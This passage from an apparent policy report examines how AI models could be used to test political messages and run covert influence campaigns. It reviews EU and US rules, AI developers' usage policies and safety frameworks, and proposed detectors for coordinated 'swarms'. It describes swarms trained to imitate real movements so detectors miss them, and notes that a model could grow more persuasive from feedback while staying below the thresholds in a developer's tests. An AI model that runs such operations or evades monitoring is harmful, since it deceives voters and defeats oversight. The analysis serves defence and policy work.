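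In the published cases, investigators found operations through their shared origin, not signs of testing. Anthropic began investigating the Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. It noticed the French agency's network when several of the network's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. A shared hosting setup then linked about 70 sites to one account. Anthropic shares indicators such as web addresses and account names with other companies, which can look for the same operators on their own services.

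These indicators can expose a network without showing whether it tested its messages. To show that, someone would have to match drafts held by the AI developer with the platform's records of who saw each version. The companies would then be sharing people's AI conversations and viewing histories, a serious intrusion if the suspicion is wrong.

### What the EU rules cover

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, covers more message testing than the American rules do. It defines political advertising to include preparing a message as well as publishing it. A draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) listed focus-group companies, other research companies and data analysts among typical providers of political advertising services. A company that tested ads for a European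 party would therefore probably have to follow the regulation.

| Requirement | What it could reveal about a test |
|---|---|
| Service providers keep records for seven years | Who paid, how much and for what service |
| Each ad carries a notice | The sponsor, the cost and, where feasible, views and engagement |
| A public repository stores online ads | Every version that the sponsor published online |
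| Advertisers explain any targeting based on personal data | Which groups they chose, and whether AI helped choose them |

None of these requirements covers rejected drafts or test results, so the records would show that a party had bought a test but not what it had learned. National authorities can demand delivery of the records, normally within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the last month before a vote. Journalists, approved researchers and political actors can also ask for them, so a party could find out that a rival had hired a testing company.

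The repository would reveal tests in which a campaign publishes several versions of a message and then spends its money promoting the one with the most engagement, because anyone could compare the same engagement figures. It would not include drafts that a campaign tests only in surveys.

The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target online political ads or to optimise their delivery. Advertisers need people's explicit consent and may not profile them by characteristics such as political opinions or ethnic origin. This limits microtargeting but probably doesn't prevent A/B tests, because a simple random split does not select people by their traits. It could even make the tests more reliable, because a platform's algorithm could no longer steer each version towards different kinds of people without their consent.

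Covert operators are harder to reach because the system relies on sponsors to identify themselves truthfully and exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Under the draft guidance, a platform that hosted a post without being paid for it was also not providing a political advertising service, because the regulation itself excludes online platforms that receive no payment for the specific message. A platform therefore has no duty under this regulation to label a post from a fake citizen, even if whoever paid for the post broke the law. Fines can reach 6 percent of annual income or budget, according to Bird & Bird's *The EU Political Advertising Regulation*, but authorities would first have to identify the operator.

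### Meta and Google withdraw

Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google also said it would stop such ads (Euronews, 2025). European campaigns therefore lost both companies' A/B testing tools for political ads.

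Platforms have not fully enforced the bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians' ads were still running on Meta's platforms almost a year after the ban, although Meta rejects them when someone points them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes how platforms systemically failed to enforce their rules on political ads and coordinated fake accounts during Hungary's election in April 2026.

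Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparency in online political ads, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that people in many other countries can now find out more about online campaigning than Europeans can. It also argues that the withdrawal helped Germany's far-right AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt state election, because mainstream parties had relied more on paid ads. Before the 2025 federal election, the AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of about €14 million in political ad spending.

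The first criticism is convincing, at least for testing. A campaign that can't buy ads on Facebook can still compare messages through surveys, emails or unpaid posts, and none of these leaves an entry in an ad library. The claim about the AfD is weaker, because the 2020 experiment that removed political ads from Americans' feeds found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Germany could be different, but the spending figures alone don't show that the missing ads would have changed votes.

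The European Commission held its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* with stakeholders on 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the rules and discuss how to make compliance easier.

### Calls, texts and ads in the United States

American rules mostly apply to a communication channel or to the finished message. Federal law bans most robocalls to mobile phones unless the recipient has consented, so it covers test calls as well as final appeals. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let political callers use recorded or AI voices without consent. The group says this would help callers reach people in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

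A waiver could make testing much cheaper. In one call, an AI voice could read one of several messages to a randomly chosen person and then ask how they intend to vote. That would be a survey experiment without the recruitment fee, although the few people who stayed on the line might not resemble other voters. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, expects "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" if the agency grants the waiver. The request was still pending two weeks before the November election, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

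The laws in North Dakota and California that require campaigns to disclose a texting bot apply to every version of a message, including those in a test. Voters learn from the disclosure that they are talking to a machine, but not that other voters are getting different arguments.

Rules for ads vary by state. By 2025, more than half of the states had passed laws on deceptive AI-made election content, but most of these laws deal with what the finished ad shows. In *The AI Election Ad Surge*, Greenwood (2026) calls for a common transparency baseline because campaigns now produce more versions of ads, for more screens, faster than ever. Such a baseline could tell voters more about the ads they see, but campaigns could still privately test many drafts that they never publish.

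### What AI developers forbid

A developer's usage policy can restrict testing earlier than election law can, because it applies while someone is still writing the versions of a message. The policies differ in how much ordinary campaigning they allow. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, as well as election interference. As written, this covers even an open campaign that asks ChatGPT for ten versions of an email. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it began allowing more political writing but kept its prohibitions on deceiving voters and on targeting them for campaigns.

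A ban on all political message testing is easier to state, but it covers honest candidates as well as covert operators, and the honest candidates are more likely to obey it. A ban on only covert testing permits lawful testing, but the developer must work out who is behind a request and whether they intend to hide their involvement. Under either policy, the developer can't see how people use models on their own computers.

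Platforms have a clearer basis for acting against covert tests. Meta bans networks that use false identities, so it can remove their accounts without proving that they compared messages or persuaded anyone.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks have not treated persuasion consistently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action by models. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, the model's highest rating in any category.

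OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political use and investigations of misuse. This is defensible if the main danger is a known kind of misuse that investigators can find and stop. It is less suitable for a gradual improvement in persuasive ability, which might never produce an obvious incident.

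In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. It mentions large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to consider the risk in Europe.

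Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how strongly a model can influence people, while the simulated campaigns that Anthropic added in April 2026 measure how well a model runs an influence operation. Neither measures whether a model's messages become more persuasive as it learns from earlier results. A model could stay below a threshold in a developer's tests but improve once an operator gives it a record of which messages worked.

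### Detectors, audits and warnings

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms constantly scan for accounts that act together in ways that independent people rarely would. The scans would examine behaviour rather than decide whether posts are true. Outsiders would audit the scans, and platforms would have to disclose promptly when they flag an account. The researchers doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse to take these steps.

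Users could also switch on "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably came from a swarm and briefly explain why. The shields would score posts locally to protect privacy, and anonymous reports from many users could provide an early warning. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could corrupt this system by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents'.

The proposed "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic, civil society and international organisations, would address the problem of divided information most directly. It would combine technical evidence from different places with journalism and whistleblower reports. To protect privacy, however, it would receive only narrowly defined data, which might be enough to link accounts on two platforms but probably not to reconstruct who saw which version of a message.

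All these defences are better suited to large operations than to small tests. A comparison of ten messages on 5,000 people may not produce enough coordinated activity to stand out. But the operator would also learn little from it, even with survey answers, which most covert operators don't have. A detector that catches only large operations would therefore still stop operators from learning some of the more useful things.

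### Mistaking a movement for a swarm

Real political movements also coordinate, so a detector can mistake them for covert networks. A union, for example, may ask thousands of members to post the same text on the same evening. Suppose a platform sees 10,000 bursts of coordinated political posting in a year, of which 100 are covert. A detector that catches 90 percent of the covert bursts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag 90 covert bursts and 198 genuine ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be wrong. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the genuine bursts, about a tenth of its warnings would be wrong.

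Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train swarms to imitate genuine movements, which would make it harder to catch the swarms without wrongly flagging real groups. A flag should therefore lead to an investigation, not an automatic ban. Even a mistaken warning label can do harm, especially to a new group in the week before a vote. The demand for prompt disclosure increases this risk unless someone checks the evidence first.

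The power to flag accounts is also open to political abuse. A government that controls the auditors could have opposition groups labelled as fake or punish platforms that host them. Schroeder and colleagues warn about this and note that domestic politicians often spread a lot of misleading information themselves. Judging behaviour instead of content leaves less room for bias, but someone still has to decide how much coordination is suspicious. The researchers also propose AI agents that post clearly labelled replies to manipulation, which they consider perhaps the most dangerous of their ideas if a government controls them.

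Efforts to detect or restrict covert testing would also burden legitimate campaigns. They send many similar messages at once and change them based on the results, so their ordinary work can trigger a detector. A rule requiring campaigns to register every version would have made the Obama team file as many as 18 drafts of a single fundraising email. A large campaign could hire someone to do this, but a small one might stop testing, which would increase the advantage testing already gives rich candidates.

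A lighter rule would require campaigns and their testing companies to record who paid for a test, what outcome it measured and how many people took part, and to give these records to the authorities on request. This would add little to the records the EU already requires. But it would mainly inform the public about lawful campaigns, because covert operators would not file the records.
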